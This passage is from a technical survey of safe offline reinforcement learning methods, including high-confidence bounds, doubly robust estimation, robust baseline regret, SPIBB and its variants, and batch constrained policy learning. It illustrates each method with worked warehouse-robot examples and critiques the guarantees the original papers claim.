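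They checked the three bounds on artificial data with a long upper tail like that of importance-weighted returns, allowing a 5% error rate. In 100,000 trials at each sample size, the capped bound was never wrong, so it was too cautious. The t-test was also too cautious on small samples, but its error rate approached 5% on larger ones. The bootstrap's error rate stayed close to 5% at all sample sizes.

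On Mountain Car, the version with the capped bound never accepted a new policy with 50 episodes. It found an improvement with 900 episodes, or with 400 when it searched only mixtures with the current policy. With 5,000 episodes, all three versions found an optimal policy. When the researchers repeated the procedure, collecting new episodes with each accepted policy, the bootstrap version found improvements with as few as 50 episodes. Across these repeated runs, the share of policies wrongly accepted was below 0.6% on Mountain Car and zero on a small grid problem and the marketing problem.

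Repeated updates increase the chance of accepting at least one bad policy. The original paper claimed that this chance was at most 2δ over k rounds, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected the bound to kδ. For ten rounds at δ = 0.05, the bound is 50% rather than 10%. The true risk may be lower, but to guarantee 95% confidence over ten updates with this bound, a user has to set δ to 0.005 for each.

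*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) later applied the same tests to records from two banks' websites, evaluating policies for choosing which offer to show a visitor. The bootstrap again gave the tightest bounds, followed by the t-test and then the capped bound. Conditions were unusually favourable because the banks had shown some visitors random offers, so the researchers knew the probability of every recorded action. Most episodes were also short, since repeat visits made up only about 5% of the total. The researchers made every new policy choose a non-preferred offer 10% of the time. This added randomness brings a policy closer to the recorded one and makes it easier to evaluate, but also makes it worse than the policy the bank would like to use.

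### Using a model to steady the estimate

Another way to get by with less data is to reduce the variance of the weighted returns themselves. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a model fitted to part of the data. The model predicts Q̂(s, a), the return that the new policy would earn after taking action a in state s, and V̂(s), the average of Q̂ over the new policy's own choices in that state. The estimate for an episode runs backwards from its last step:

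$$D_t = \hat V(s_t) + \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big(r_t + \gamma D_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

Here D is zero after the end of the episode. The model supplies a prediction, and the importance weight multiplies only the prediction's error. For a single decision with a weight of 50, a reward of 10 and a prediction of 9, importance sampling gives 500, while the doubly robust estimate is 9 + 50 × (10 − 9) = 59. A poor model makes the corrections large and the estimate noisy, but the estimate is still right on average if the behaviour policy's probabilities are known and the model comes from separate data.

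Jiang and Li tested the doubly robust method on Mountain Car, with episodes of up to 100 steps and a behaviour policy that chose among three actions at random. They evaluated four target policies, which differed in how much random behaviour they retained, using 5,000 episodes for each. The doubly robust method needs some of these episodes to fit its model. With a suitable split between fitting and evaluation, it still had a smaller error for every target policy than importance sampling on all 5,000 episodes.

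Jiang and Li then used the estimates to decide whether to replace the random policy. The algorithm scored each candidate by its estimated performance minus C standard errors, chose the highest score, and kept the random policy if no score beat that policy's performance. Doubly robust estimates led to much larger improvements, because with importance sampling the algorithm could not approve policies that differed much from the random one. Most candidates were good, so an algorithm that approved everything would also have done well. Jiang and Li therefore repeated the experiment with candidates they had deliberately trained to perform badly. With 5,000 episodes and the same C, using doubly robust estimates was at least as safe as using importance sampling.

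This is good evidence that the estimates are useful, but the procedure doesn't have a strict guarantee. The margin relies on a normal approximation, and the algorithm chose the best of 40 scored candidates instead of testing one on fresh data. Mountain Car is also a favourable case because the car's movements are deterministic. Jiang and Li prove that if one assumes nothing about the structure of the environment, no unbiased estimator can have a variance below

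$$\sum_{t=1}^{H+1} \mathbb{E}\big[w_{1:t-1}^2\,\mathrm{Var}_t\big(V(s_t)\big)\big]$$

where H is the length of the episode, w is the importance weight accumulated before step t, and the variance term measures how much chance in the environment affects the value of the next state. In a deterministic environment, that term is zero after the starting state. In a random one it is not, and the squared weights multiply it. In the coin-flip example, the average squared weight doubles at every step and exceeds one million after 20. A perfect model doesn't remove this part of the variance, so long episodes with real randomness remain hard.

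Thomas and Brunskill soon extended the doubly robust estimator in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* and reported mean squared error that was often orders of magnitude lower than that of existing methods. In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017) combined this estimator with the bootstrap and obtained tighter approximate bounds from fewer episodes than earlier bootstrap methods. They still recommend the exact capped bound when safety must be strictly guaranteed and there is enough data.

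Hanna and colleagues also point out that importance weights require the behaviour policy's action probabilities, which medical records don't contain. In that case, they say, an estimate based purely on a learned model may be the only option. If the model can't represent the true environment, such an estimate can stay wrong no matter how many records there are.

### Comparing two policies in the same model

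Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, work with a model throughout but do not trust a single one. They start from the transition probabilities P̂ obtained by counting, and attach an error e(s, a) to each state–action pair. The set of plausible models contains every P that satisfies

$$\sum_{s'} \big|P(s'\mid s,a) - \hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big| \le e(s,a) \quad\text{for all } s, a$$

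If N(s, a) is the number of times the pair occurs in the records, the set contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ when

$$e(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)}\ln\frac{|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. This is demanding. The sum of differences can never exceed 2, so an error of 2 or more rules out no model at all. With ten states, four actions and δ = 0.05, a pair needs 7 records before the set excludes anything, and about 2,700 to bring the error down to 0.1. With 1,000 states, it needs 353 records before the set excludes anything.

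The obvious way to use such a set is to accept a new policy only if its worst case beats the baseline. Suppose the warehouse robot's old and new routes share a first stretch whose value, based on the data, could be anywhere from 0 to 10, with a best estimate of 5. After that stretch, the new route earns 3 and the old route earns 2.

| Value of the shared stretch | New policy | Baseline | Difference |
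|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 5 | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| 10 | 13 | 12 | +1 |

The new policy's worst case, 3, is below the baseline's estimated performance, 7, so a test that compares these two numbers rejects the new policy. The test that Petrik and colleagues describe as standard is stricter, because it compares the worst case with the baseline's best case, 12. The baseline would fail either test if compared with itself. But the shared stretch can't be worth 0 for one policy and 10 for the other, so the new policy is better by 1 in every plausible model.

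Petrik and colleagues therefore compare the two policies within each model and maximise the smallest difference:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P} \big(\rho(\pi,P) - \rho(\pi_b,P)\big)$$

The minimum runs over all plausible models. The method minimises robust baseline regret, where regret is how far the new policy falls short of the baseline. The baseline scores zero, so the best score is never negative. If the true model is one of the plausible models, the chosen policy therefore does at least as well as the baseline. With the error formula above, this holds with probability at least 1 − δ, which is the safe policy improvement (SPI) guarantee with ζ = 0. The method can change the policy in well-recorded states and keep the baseline elsewhere, whereas the test of Thomas and colleagues accepts or rejects a candidate as a whole.

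The solution may have to choose actions at random. In one of the paper's examples, the baseline earns 2 under one plausible model and 1 under the other. One alternative action earns 3 and 1, so it gains 1 over the baseline, but only in the first model. Another earns 2 and 2, so it gains 1 only in the second. Neither action guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with a fair coin gains 1/2 on average in both models.

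### A tractable version and its assumptions

Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows polynomially with its size. Finding the worst model is NP-hard even when the new policy is fixed. When only one policy matters, an algorithm can look for the worst transitions by working backwards state by state. With two policies, the same transitions affect both returns. How much a state's transitions affect each return depends on how often that policy reaches the state, which depends on the transitions chosen elsewhere.

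Their approximate algorithm sets the error to zero for every action that the baseline takes. The baseline then has the same return in all remaining models, so the problem becomes an ordinary worst-case maximisation that can be solved in polynomial time. In the warehouse example, the shared stretch is now worth exactly 5 and the new policy earns 8 against the baseline's 7, so the algorithm accepts it.

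The paper gives two reasons for this shortcut. The baseline often produced the data, so its own actions should be well recorded, and errors in the estimated transitions for those actions often affect both policies alike. The first reason holds only in states that the baseline visits often. Suppose a new route leads the robot to a corner of the warehouse that the baseline almost never reaches. The algorithm treats the outcome of the baseline's action there as exactly known, even if the data contain only three records of that action. The true model may then lie outside the reduced set, and the proof of safety no longer applies.

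The first reason is also hard to reconcile with the paper's assumption that the baseline is deterministic. If such a baseline had produced all the records, they would contain only the baseline's action in each state, so they could not justify choosing a different one.

Petrik and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated problems. In the first, a policy guides customers through a website, and the baseline ignores how satisfied they are. A policy that acted at random collected the data, so this experiment does not test the case described in the first reason. Averaged over 40 runs, the approximate algorithm clearly outperformed the others when samples were few, while the policy computed from simple counts could be much worse than the baseline. The second problem was trading electricity with a battery. The battery's physics was known and only how prices move had to be learned, so the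 uncertainty concerned ten price levels instead of 1,000 state–action pairs. The baseline used a coarser price scale with three levels. The approximate algorithm did best in most cases, but this result averages only five runs.

Hanna and colleagues criticise a closely related bound by Chow and colleagues, also based on worst-case models, because computing it requires a bound on the error of every transition and it doesn't extend to continuous states. The same objection applies to robust baseline regret as Petrik and colleagues formulate it. A robot's position and speed, for example, take infinitely many values, so almost no state occurs twice in the records and counting visits can't bound the error. SPIBB, the next major method, also began with countable states, but it replaced the search over models with a simple rule for when to copy the baseline.

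## 2017–2024: copying the baseline where data are scarce

Petrik and colleagues made robust baseline regret tractable by treating the outcomes of the baseline's own actions as exactly known. Laroche and colleagues point out that if the baseline has some chance of taking every action, this means assuming zero error everywhere, and the method reduces to estimating outcomes from raw counts. Their alternative, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), copies the baseline where data are scarce. It first circulated as a preprint in 2017 and appeared in 2019.

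### The rule in one state

The user supplies the records, the baseline's action probabilities and a threshold N. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Count how often each state–action pair occurs in the records.
2. For every pair with fewer than N records, copy the baseline's probability of taking that action.
3. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.
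4. Re-estimate the values under the new policy and repeat step 3 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the warehouse robot reaches a junction with four aisles, A to D, and N is 5. (The counts below are more lopsided than this baseline would usually produce, which keeps the arithmetic short.)

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline's probability | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Records | 40 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
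| Estimated value | 1 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Plain counting | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SPIBB | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| SPIBB, looser variant | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

Plain counting sends the robot down C every time, based on three trips. SPIBB keeps the probability of C at 0.2 and D at 0.1, because both have fewer than five records. It gives the remaining 0.7 to B, the better of the two aisles with enough data.

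The looser variant, which Laroche and colleagues write as Π≤b-SPIBB, lets the robot take a rarely recorded action less often than the baseline does, but not more often. In the example, it drops D, whose estimate is low, and gives that action's 0.1 probability to B. It leaves C's probability unchanged because C's estimate is high. If the three trips through C had gone badly and its estimate were 0.5, the variant would drop C as well and always take B, whereas the original rule would still send the robot down C one time in five.

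### What happens to a dangerous action

Now let C be the aisle where people work, with a 20% chance of an unsafe visit on each pass. There is a 51% chance that three recorded passes include no unsafe visit. In that case, plain counting would send the robot down C every time. SPIBB does much better, but it still sends the robot down C with probability 0.2 because C is rare in the data. Three unsafe passes would not change this probability, since the rule in step 2 depends only on the count. The original algorithm therefore preserves the baseline's dangerous actions wherever they are too rare to have left many records.

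The looser variant can remove C only if the danger lowers C's estimated value. It keeps C if the reward omits unsafe visits or if the few recorded passes were lucky.

Copying the probability also doesn't keep constant how often the robot uses the aisle. If the baseline reaches this junction on one trip in ten, it goes through C on 2% of trips. A new policy that reaches the junction on every trip goes through C on 20% of them, although the probability of choosing C at the junction is unchanged. SPIBB also raises the probability of B, which has plenty of records, from 0.3 to 0.7, even if B is the dangerous aisle. The method doesn't prevent this because its guarantee covers only return. In later versions, Satija and colleagues add a separate comparison for each objective, and Galesloot and colleagues add a filter on risky actions.

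### Why the guarantee holds, and what it costs

Even when the robot copies the baseline where data are scarce, it will still enter states about which the learner knows little. Laroche and colleagues handle this in their proof by changing what counts as an action. Suppose the robot chooses B and then passes through several states where it must copy the baseline. The proof treats the whole stretch, from the choice of B to the next free choice, as one long action. Because the baseline collected the records, each recorded use of B is also a sample of what happens when the baseline takes over afterwards. The learner therefore has enough samples of every long action it can choose, even if it has few samples of the steps inside.

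With enough samples, the estimated model predicts the performance of any permitted policy to within a known margin. The baseline is itself a permitted policy, so a comparison between it and the new policy can be wrong by at most twice that margin. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the baseline by no more than

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big(\hat\rho(\pi)-\hat\rho(\pi_b)\big)$$

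Here V_max is the largest possible size of a return, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and ρ̂ is performance in the estimated model. The last term is the learner's expected gain, which offsets part of the error when it is large.

This proof does not apply to the looser variant. It also does not apply if a policy other than the baseline collected the dataset, because the records would not show what the baseline does after B.

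For a small problem with 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, V_max = 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the paper's formula for plain counting requires about 8.2 million records of every state–action pair. SPIBB doesn't need that many for every pair, because it copies the baseline where records are scarce. But for the pairs it does change, its own theorem requires four times as many records, so N has to be about 32.8 million, leaving out the expected gain. Laroche and colleagues suspect that a tighter proof could halve the error margin, which would bring N back to 8.2 million, but they have not found one.

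In the main test problem, the baseline earns 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. A learner that expected to capture that whole gain of 0.2 could tolerate an error of 0.3 and still guarantee ζ = 0.1. Even then, N would be about 3.6 million. Lengthening the planning horizon by raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies all these values of N by 25. This growth is still slower than the exponential growth with importance sampling.

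In practice, researchers set N lower than this, at values such as 5, 10 and 20. At N = 20, the error term in the 25-state problem is about 128, so the theorem guarantees only that the new policy's return is at most about 128 below the baseline's. Every return lies between 0 and 1, so this bound rules nothing out. The theorem shows that the method becomes safe as N grows, but it gives no useful guarantee for the policies researchers have actually trained with it. The evidence for those policies comes from experiments.

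### Experiments with small thresholds

The main test is a 5 × 5 grid in which an agent must travel from one corner to the opposite one. It moves in its chosen direction 75% of the time and otherwise slips sideways or backwards. Laroche and colleagues did 100,000 runs for each dataset size. In each run, they generated new data, trained a policy with each algorithm, and computed the policy's true performance. They report the average and the 1%-CVaR, which here is the average over the worst 1,000 runs.

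Plain counting improved on the baseline on average but sometimes produced catastrophic policies, even with very large datasets, because the baseline takes some actions so rarely that they still appear only once or twice. The other methods failed in their own ways:

- Worst-case planning without a baseline learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and ignored the goal.
- Petrik and colleagues' penalty method, which subtracts κ/√n from the reward of an action with n records, did very well on average at κ = 0.003. At 0.002 it behaved like plain counting and at 0.004 it ignored the goal. Even at the best setting it had catastrophic runs on small datasets.
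- The test of Thomas and colleagues was close to safe but slow to improve. Its best setting allowed the guarantee to fail 90% of the time.

SPIBB's looser variant lacks the original's proof but was safer in this test. Even the average of its worst 1,000 runs stayed above the baseline. The original did slightly worse, and fell a little below the baseline when N was low and the data contained only ten trajectories.

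Laroche and colleagues then collected the data with a policy that moved at random. Both versions still beat the competitors, but neither was completely safe when N was 10 or below and there were 20 trajectories or fewer. The original version now did slightly better than the variant. According to Laroche and colleagues, the variant had benefited from a bias in the earlier data, where the recorded actions tended to be better than average. The variant therefore calls for caution when the data come from a policy less competent than the baseline.

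Further tests used randomly generated problems with 50 states, 4 actions and baselines of varying quality. With a poor baseline, only a tenth of the way from random behaviour to the best policy, SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets, and plain counting did better in both average performance and safety. With a baseline nine tenths of the way to the best policy, only the SPIBB versions were safe by the paper's standard, which tolerates some loss.

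A hospital or warehouse could not repeat these careful experiments because it has one dataset and no simulator to measure the true performance of 100,000 trained policies. It therefore has no comparable way to find out whether N should be 5 or 50.

#### The neural version

For continuous states, SPIBB-DQN replaces the counts with pseudo-counts. An action's pseudo-count in a given state is the sum of 1 − d over all recorded uses of that action in states at a distance d below 1. A neural network then estimates the value of each action, as in the standard deep Q-network (DQN) algorithm on which SPIBB-DQN builds.

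An ordinary DQN values a state by its best-looking action. At the junction above that would be 9, from the three lucky trips through C. SPIBB-DQN uses the value of what the robot is permitted to do:

$$0.2\times 9 + 0.1\times 0 + 0.7\times 2 = 3.2$$

The lucky estimate still counts, but only with the baseline's weight of 0.2, so it inflates the value of earlier states far less.

In the test, a simulated helicopter with nine possible thrusts had to leave a region near one corner without exceeding a speed limit. Over 300 runs, an ordinary DQN did much worse than the baseline on average, and the worst tenth of its runs got the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average at every threshold from 1 upwards, and in the worst tenth of runs at every threshold from 8 upwards. No theorem covers SPIBB-DQN, and Laroche and colleagues chose the task partly because distance is a reasonable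 guide to similarity for a helicopter's position and speed.

### An error budget instead of a threshold

With N = 5, four records count for nothing and five count fully. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace this cut-off with a budget. Each state–action pair has an error e(s, a) that shrinks with the square root of its count, and in every state the new policy must satisfy

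$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big| \le \epsilon$$

The robot can make large changes among well-recorded actions or small ones among poorly recorded actions. A faster, approximate version of the algorithm moves probability from the action with the lowest value to the one that offers the greatest improvement per unit of error.

If the error at the junction is taken to be 1/√count, it is 0.16 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.58 for C. D has no records, so its error is infinite and its probability cannot change. With ε = 0.2, the best use of the budget is to move probability from A to C. Each unit moved uses 0.74 of the budget and appears to gain 8. The budget covers a move of 0.27, so C rises from 0.2 to 0.47. Soft-SPIBB is less rigid than SPIBB, but it can more than double the use of a dangerous aisle based on three lucky trips.

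#### The proof that failed

Nadjahi and colleagues presented the method as provably safe. Their main theorem assumes that uncertainty does not grow much from one step to the next. Specifically, the error of the next state–action pair must be, on average, at most κ times the error of the current one, for some κ below 1/γ.

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) shows that this assumption fails in very simple problems. Suppose one state leads to either of two final states with equal probability, and the records contain 100 visits to it. If each final state gets 50 of those visits, its error is 1/√50, or 0.141, against 0.1 for the first state. The ratio is 1.41, but γ = 0.95 requires a ratio below 1.053. An uneven split makes the average error larger still, and more data don't help, because every count grows in proportion. Two final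 states are enough to break the assumption for any γ above about 0.707, and a smaller γ takes more final states.

The branching that produces this pattern is common in realistic problems. Scholl and colleagues checked the random problems that Nadjahi and colleagues had used as a benchmark. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption for every pair. The benchmark experiments used a discount factor of 0.95. Meanwhile, others had repeated the claim of provable safety.

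The repair builds on another theorem in the original paper, which avoids the assumption but adds a condition. In every state, the new policy's actions must be at least as good on average as the baseline's, judged by their estimated values under the baseline. The original algorithms did not enforce this condition, so Scholl and colleagues add it to the optimisation. They also estimate the values differently, by averaging the returns that followed each action in the data, because they could not justify the original error bound for values computed from a learned model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy then falls short of the baseline by at most εG_max/(1 − γ), where G_max bounds the size of any return. The proof requires the averaged returns to be independent.

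A small budget limits how far the robot's policy can shift toward aisle C. With ε = 0.01 and the full error formula at δ = 0.05 for a problem with 25 states and 4 actions, the probability of choosing C could rise only from 0.200 to about 0.203. The extra condition alone wouldn't keep the robot out of C, since C's inflated estimate makes the shift look like an improvement.

#### Performance with and without a meaningful guarantee

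Scholl and colleagues compared the methods on the random problems and on Wet Chicken, a benchmark in which a boat gets more reward the closer it stays to a waterfall. With 10,000 runs each, methods that penalise uncertain actions tended to have the best averages. Methods that restrict the policy, including the SPIBB family, had better results in the worst 1% of runs when data were scarce. The best of the SPIBB family was a new heuristic, with no safety proof, that counts only increases in an action's probability against the error budget. The repaired version of Soft-SPIBB performed almost as well as the original.

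However, the best-performing settings had δ = 1, at which the theorem guarantees nothing, so Scholl and colleagues repeated the Wet Chicken test with settings that give a usable guarantee. The baseline earned 29.5, and they set ε so that the new policy would provably earn at least 21.5.

With 10,000 recorded steps, the worst 1% of runs of the repaired method averaged 29.7, hardly different from the baseline. With a million steps they averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with an error formula that accounts for the variance of the returns. The best possible policy earns 43.1. The guarantee held in every run, which suggests that it is too loose. The records form one long trajectory, whose overlapping returns are not independent, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover this test.

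They left out the original SPIBB because it would have needed a threshold of about 1.8 million records per pair, though the formula gives nearly 2.1 million with their stated δ of 0.05. DUIPI, which estimates the variance of each action's value, did best with a million steps. Its worst 1% averaged 38.0, above the guaranteed 37.6, but the guarantee relies on approximations, including the assumption that the values are normally distributed.

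In Wet Chicken, a boat that goes over the waterfall goes back to its starting point, where rewards are low. There is no other penalty, so two policies with the same return count as equally safe even if one goes over the waterfall far more often.

### Smaller sample sizes from a better proof

Much of SPIBB's data requirement comes from the term 2^|S| in its theorem. This term is there because an action might lead to any state, and it makes N grow roughly in proportion to the number of states. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) remove the term by describing the environment differently.

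Suppose an aisle can lead to five places. Instead of treating the result as one draw among five, they treat it as a series of yes-or-no questions: did the robot end up in the first place? If not, was it the second? Each question has only two possible answers, so the bound for it is much tighter. The price is a large number of extra intermediate states, up to about |S|²|A| in total, but this number enters the formula only through a logarithm:

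$$N = \frac{32V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{8\,|S|^2|A|^2}{\delta}$$

Nobody has to carry out the conversion, which appears only in the proof. The algorithm stays the same and its guarantee improves. With 4 actions, γ = 0.95, V_max = 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and without the expected gain, the formulas require these numbers of records per changed pair:

| States | SPIBB's theorem | *More for Less* |
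|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32.8 million | 18.3 million |
| 100 | 101 million | 21.8 million |
| 1,000 | 903 million | 27.7 million |

A further refinement replaces the general error bound with an exact calculation for two outcomes, which lowers the figure for 25 states to about 13 million. Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that such numbers are still infeasible in practice.

Their experiments therefore use the result indirectly. They picked an ordinary SPIBB threshold, worked out the guarantee it implies, and found the lower threshold that gives the same guarantee under the new proof. In a 25-state problem, a threshold of 20 becomes about 11. On the grid, the refined version began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as standard SPIBB, and tests on Wet Chicken and a 376-state problem showed the same trend. Lower thresholds work well in these problems, but both thresholds are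 far too low for the shared guarantee to be meaningful, so the experiments don't show that the policies are safe in the theorem's sense.

### When nobody knows the baseline's probabilities

SPIBB needs the baseline's action probabilities, which a hospital's records don't contain. The obvious substitute is to estimate them from the same records, as the share of visits to a state on which each action occurred. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, analyse this approach. The allowed shortfall grows by

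$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A|+4\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}}$$

where R_max is the largest reward, n is the number of recorded trajectories, and the chance of failure rises by 2δ′. Raising the threshold N doesn't reduce this term. Only more trajectories do, and a few very long ones are no substitute for many. For 25 states and 4 actions, with R_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ′ = 0.025, keeping the extra shortfall below 0.1 takes about 25 million trajectories. The theorem also applies only to methods that are safe with the true baseline. The paper extends it to Soft-SPIBB, but that part fell with Soft-SPIBB's own proof.

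As with SPIBB itself, performance in the experiments was far better than the bound guarantees. On random problems with a strong baseline, a threshold of 7 and 250,000 repetitions, SPIBB did slightly better on average with an estimated baseline than with the true one. Its bad runs were worse with the estimated baseline on small datasets, but the difference largely disappeared at around 100 trajectories.

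The helicopter was a harder test because a neural network had to learn the baseline's behaviour from examples. The true baseline scored 2.27. Simão and colleagues trained each method on 1,000 datasets of each size. They set the SPIBB threshold to 1 for the smaller datasets and 3 for the larger ones.

| Method | Runs that beat the baseline, 3,000 transitions | Average score | Runs that beat the baseline, 10,000 transitions | Average score |
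|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true baseline | 92.8% | 2.85 | 99.2% | 3.34 |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 58.2% | 2.29 | 97.3% | 2.97 |
| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 99.0% | 2.99 | 100% | 3.54 |
| Soft-SPIBB, estimated baseline | 76.0% | 2.48 | 99.6% | 3.30 |
| Reward penalty for rare actions | 0.6% | 0.37 | 87.6% | 3.16 |
| Double DQN, no safeguard | 0.1% | −0.77 | 7.6% | 0.25 |

With 10,000 transitions, not knowing the baseline makes little difference. With 3,000, SPIBB with an estimated baseline beats the true baseline only slightly more than half the time. The weak point is the estimate, since a policy that only imitated the records scored just 1.47. Soft-SPIBB did best in every column, even though it has no valid proof.

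An estimated baseline can understate or overstate how often a dangerous action is taken. If the doctors give a risky drug to 5% of patients in some state and the records contain 20 such patients, there is a 36% chance that none of them received it. The estimated probability is then zero, and the new policy never uses the drug in that state. If two of the 20 received it, the estimate is 10%, and SPIBB with a threshold of 5 copies that estimate, so the new policy gives the drug twice as often as the doctors do.

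### Changing only a few decisions

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) avoids estimating the baseline by leaving it in place. The algorithm looks for decision points, states where some action has at least N records and an estimated value no lower than the state's average under the old policy. At a decision point, it recommends the best of these actions. Everywhere else it returns "defer", and the doctor or the old controller decides as before. Training therefore doesn't require the old policy's probabilities, but evaluating the combined system requires either the old policy or a trial in which its recommendations don't affect patients.

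To plan ahead, the algorithm builds a smaller model that contains only the decision points. If a recorded patient went from one decision point to the next in six steps, the model treats the six steps as a single transition with their total reward. This uses data that other methods discard. Sharma and colleagues give an example in which a good action can lead to many different states, each rare in the records. A method that penalises rare states avoids the action, even though it was recorded many times and nearly always ended well. This problem does not arise if the method uses only the total return after the action.

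They also prove bounds that depend on the threshold and the data but not on the numbers of states and actions, so the 2^|S| in SPIBB's bound does not appear. Because the result is a short list of changes, a clinician can review each one before anyone adopts it. No earlier method in this line allows such a review, and for a hospital this may matter more than the tighter bound.

Deferring can remove a dangerous action that copying would keep. If we treat the estimated values at the junction as average recorded returns, the state's average over its 55 records is 1.65. Aisle B has 12 records and a value of 2, so it qualifies, and the robot takes it every time. The probability of taking the dangerous aisle C drops from 0.2 to zero, whereas SPIBB would have kept it at 0.2.

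But this depends on B beating the state's average. If the three trips through C had been luckier still, with a mean return of 20, that average would be 2.25 and neither A nor B would reach it. The algorithm would defer to the old policy, which would keep sending the robot down C one time in five.

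## 2019–2022: limiting expected cost from recorded data

When a learner copies the old policy or defers to it, the rate of unsafe visits depends largely on that policy. A cost budget limits the rate independently of the old policy, but the learner then has to know how much cost a new policy would incur before anyone has run it. Online methods run the policy, count the unsafe visits and adjust. In *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) instead estimated the cost from recorded data. As far as they knew, nobody had studied constrained learning from fixed data before.

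### A price for each unit of cost

Their method charges the policy a price λ for each unit of cost and adjusts the price in rounds:

1. Subtract λ times the recorded cost from every recorded reward, and find the best policy for these adjusted rewards.
2. Estimate from the same records how much cost that policy would incur.
3. Raise the price if the estimate exceeds the budget κ, and lower it if there is room to spare.
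4. Add the policy to a list, and stop once the list as a whole is close enough to optimal.

The result is a mixture. Before each episode, the system draws one policy at random from the list and follows it to the end.

In the warehouse with only Slow and Fast, the preferred policy flips from always-Fast to always-Slow at a price of 25, and neither policy's cost equals the budget of 0.05. Suppose each round changes the price by ten times the gap between cost and budget. A round with Fast, which costs 0.2, raises the price by 1.5, and a round with Slow, which costs nothing, lowers it by 0.5. The price therefore stays near 25, with three Slow rounds for every Fast one, and the mixture takes Fast on 25% of trips, which is the best policy within the budget. The main version of the algorithm multiplies the price, but an appendix gives an additive version like this one.

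Calvo-Fullana and colleagues objected that adjusting weights during training doesn't generally converge to an optimal policy. Keeping the whole list of policies avoids this problem. A user who wants a single policy can pick the best one on the list, as Le and colleagues suggest, but in the warehouse example that policy is always-Slow, which gives up 1.25 of return.

Both routines consist of repeated regressions. To find the best policy, *fitted Q iteration* starts from an arbitrary estimate Q of each action's future value. For every record it computes the adjusted reward plus γ times the highest Q available in the next state, fits a new Q to these numbers, and repeats. To estimate a policy's cost, Le and colleagues introduced *fitted Q evaluation*, which fits Q to

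$$c + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

The next state s′ comes from the record, but the next action is the one the new policy would take there. The routine doesn't need the behaviour policy's probabilities. It also doesn't multiply weights along an episode, so it avoids the exploding weights that make importance sampling fail on long episodes. However, if no record contains the new policy's action in s′, the regression has to extrapolate from other records.

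### Two simulated tests

One test used FrozenLake, in which an agent must reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid with holes. Stepping into a hole cost 1, and the budget was 0.1, roughly three quarters of the behaviour policy's cost. From 5,000 recorded trajectories, the method learned a policy that stayed within the budget and reached the goal about as well as an agent trained online without any limit. This was an easy case because a fall ends the episode without reward, so even a policy trained only to reach the goal would learn to avoid holes. The data may also have contained unusually many falls. The main text describes the trajectories as shortest paths with random mistakes added, but according to an appendix, 95% of the actions were random.

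The harder test was a racing game with camera images as states, 12 actions and about 94,000 recorded transitions. The policy had to drive fast while limiting both its braking and its distance from the lane centre to 75% of the levels of an agent trained online. After several early rounds with too much braking, the mixture of policies met both limits and drove about as well as the online agent. In a grid search over fixed penalty weights, only about 10% of the policies met both limits, and one of the two learning algorithms produced none of them.

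In the racing game, importance sampling typically gave an estimate of zero because the policy and the game were deterministic and recorded episodes ran to as many as 469 steps. A false zero is worse for cost than for return, because it makes a dangerous policy look perfectly safe instead of only leading the operator to reject a good one. Fitted Q evaluation was much more accurate in this game.

### The cap on the price

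The algorithm needs an upper limit B on the price, and this limit affects how well the policy keeps to the budget. Suppose that the mixture exceeds the budget by x. At the highest price, this lowers its score by Bx. The stopping rule doesn't allow the score to be more than a tolerance ω below the return of the best policy within the budget, so, leaving estimation error aside,

$$x \le \frac{\text{extra return from breaking the budget} + \omega}{B}$$

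In FrozenLake the return was at most 1 and the cap B was 30, so the rule allows an excess of about 0.03 on a budget of 0.1. (In the printed theorem, the corresponding term never falls below twice the largest one-step cost, however high B is. This looks like an error, since the paper concludes that a large B makes the excess small.) Raising B reduces the allowed excess, but the theorem's data requirement grows roughly with the fourth power of B, so a cap ten times higher requires about 10,000 times as many records.

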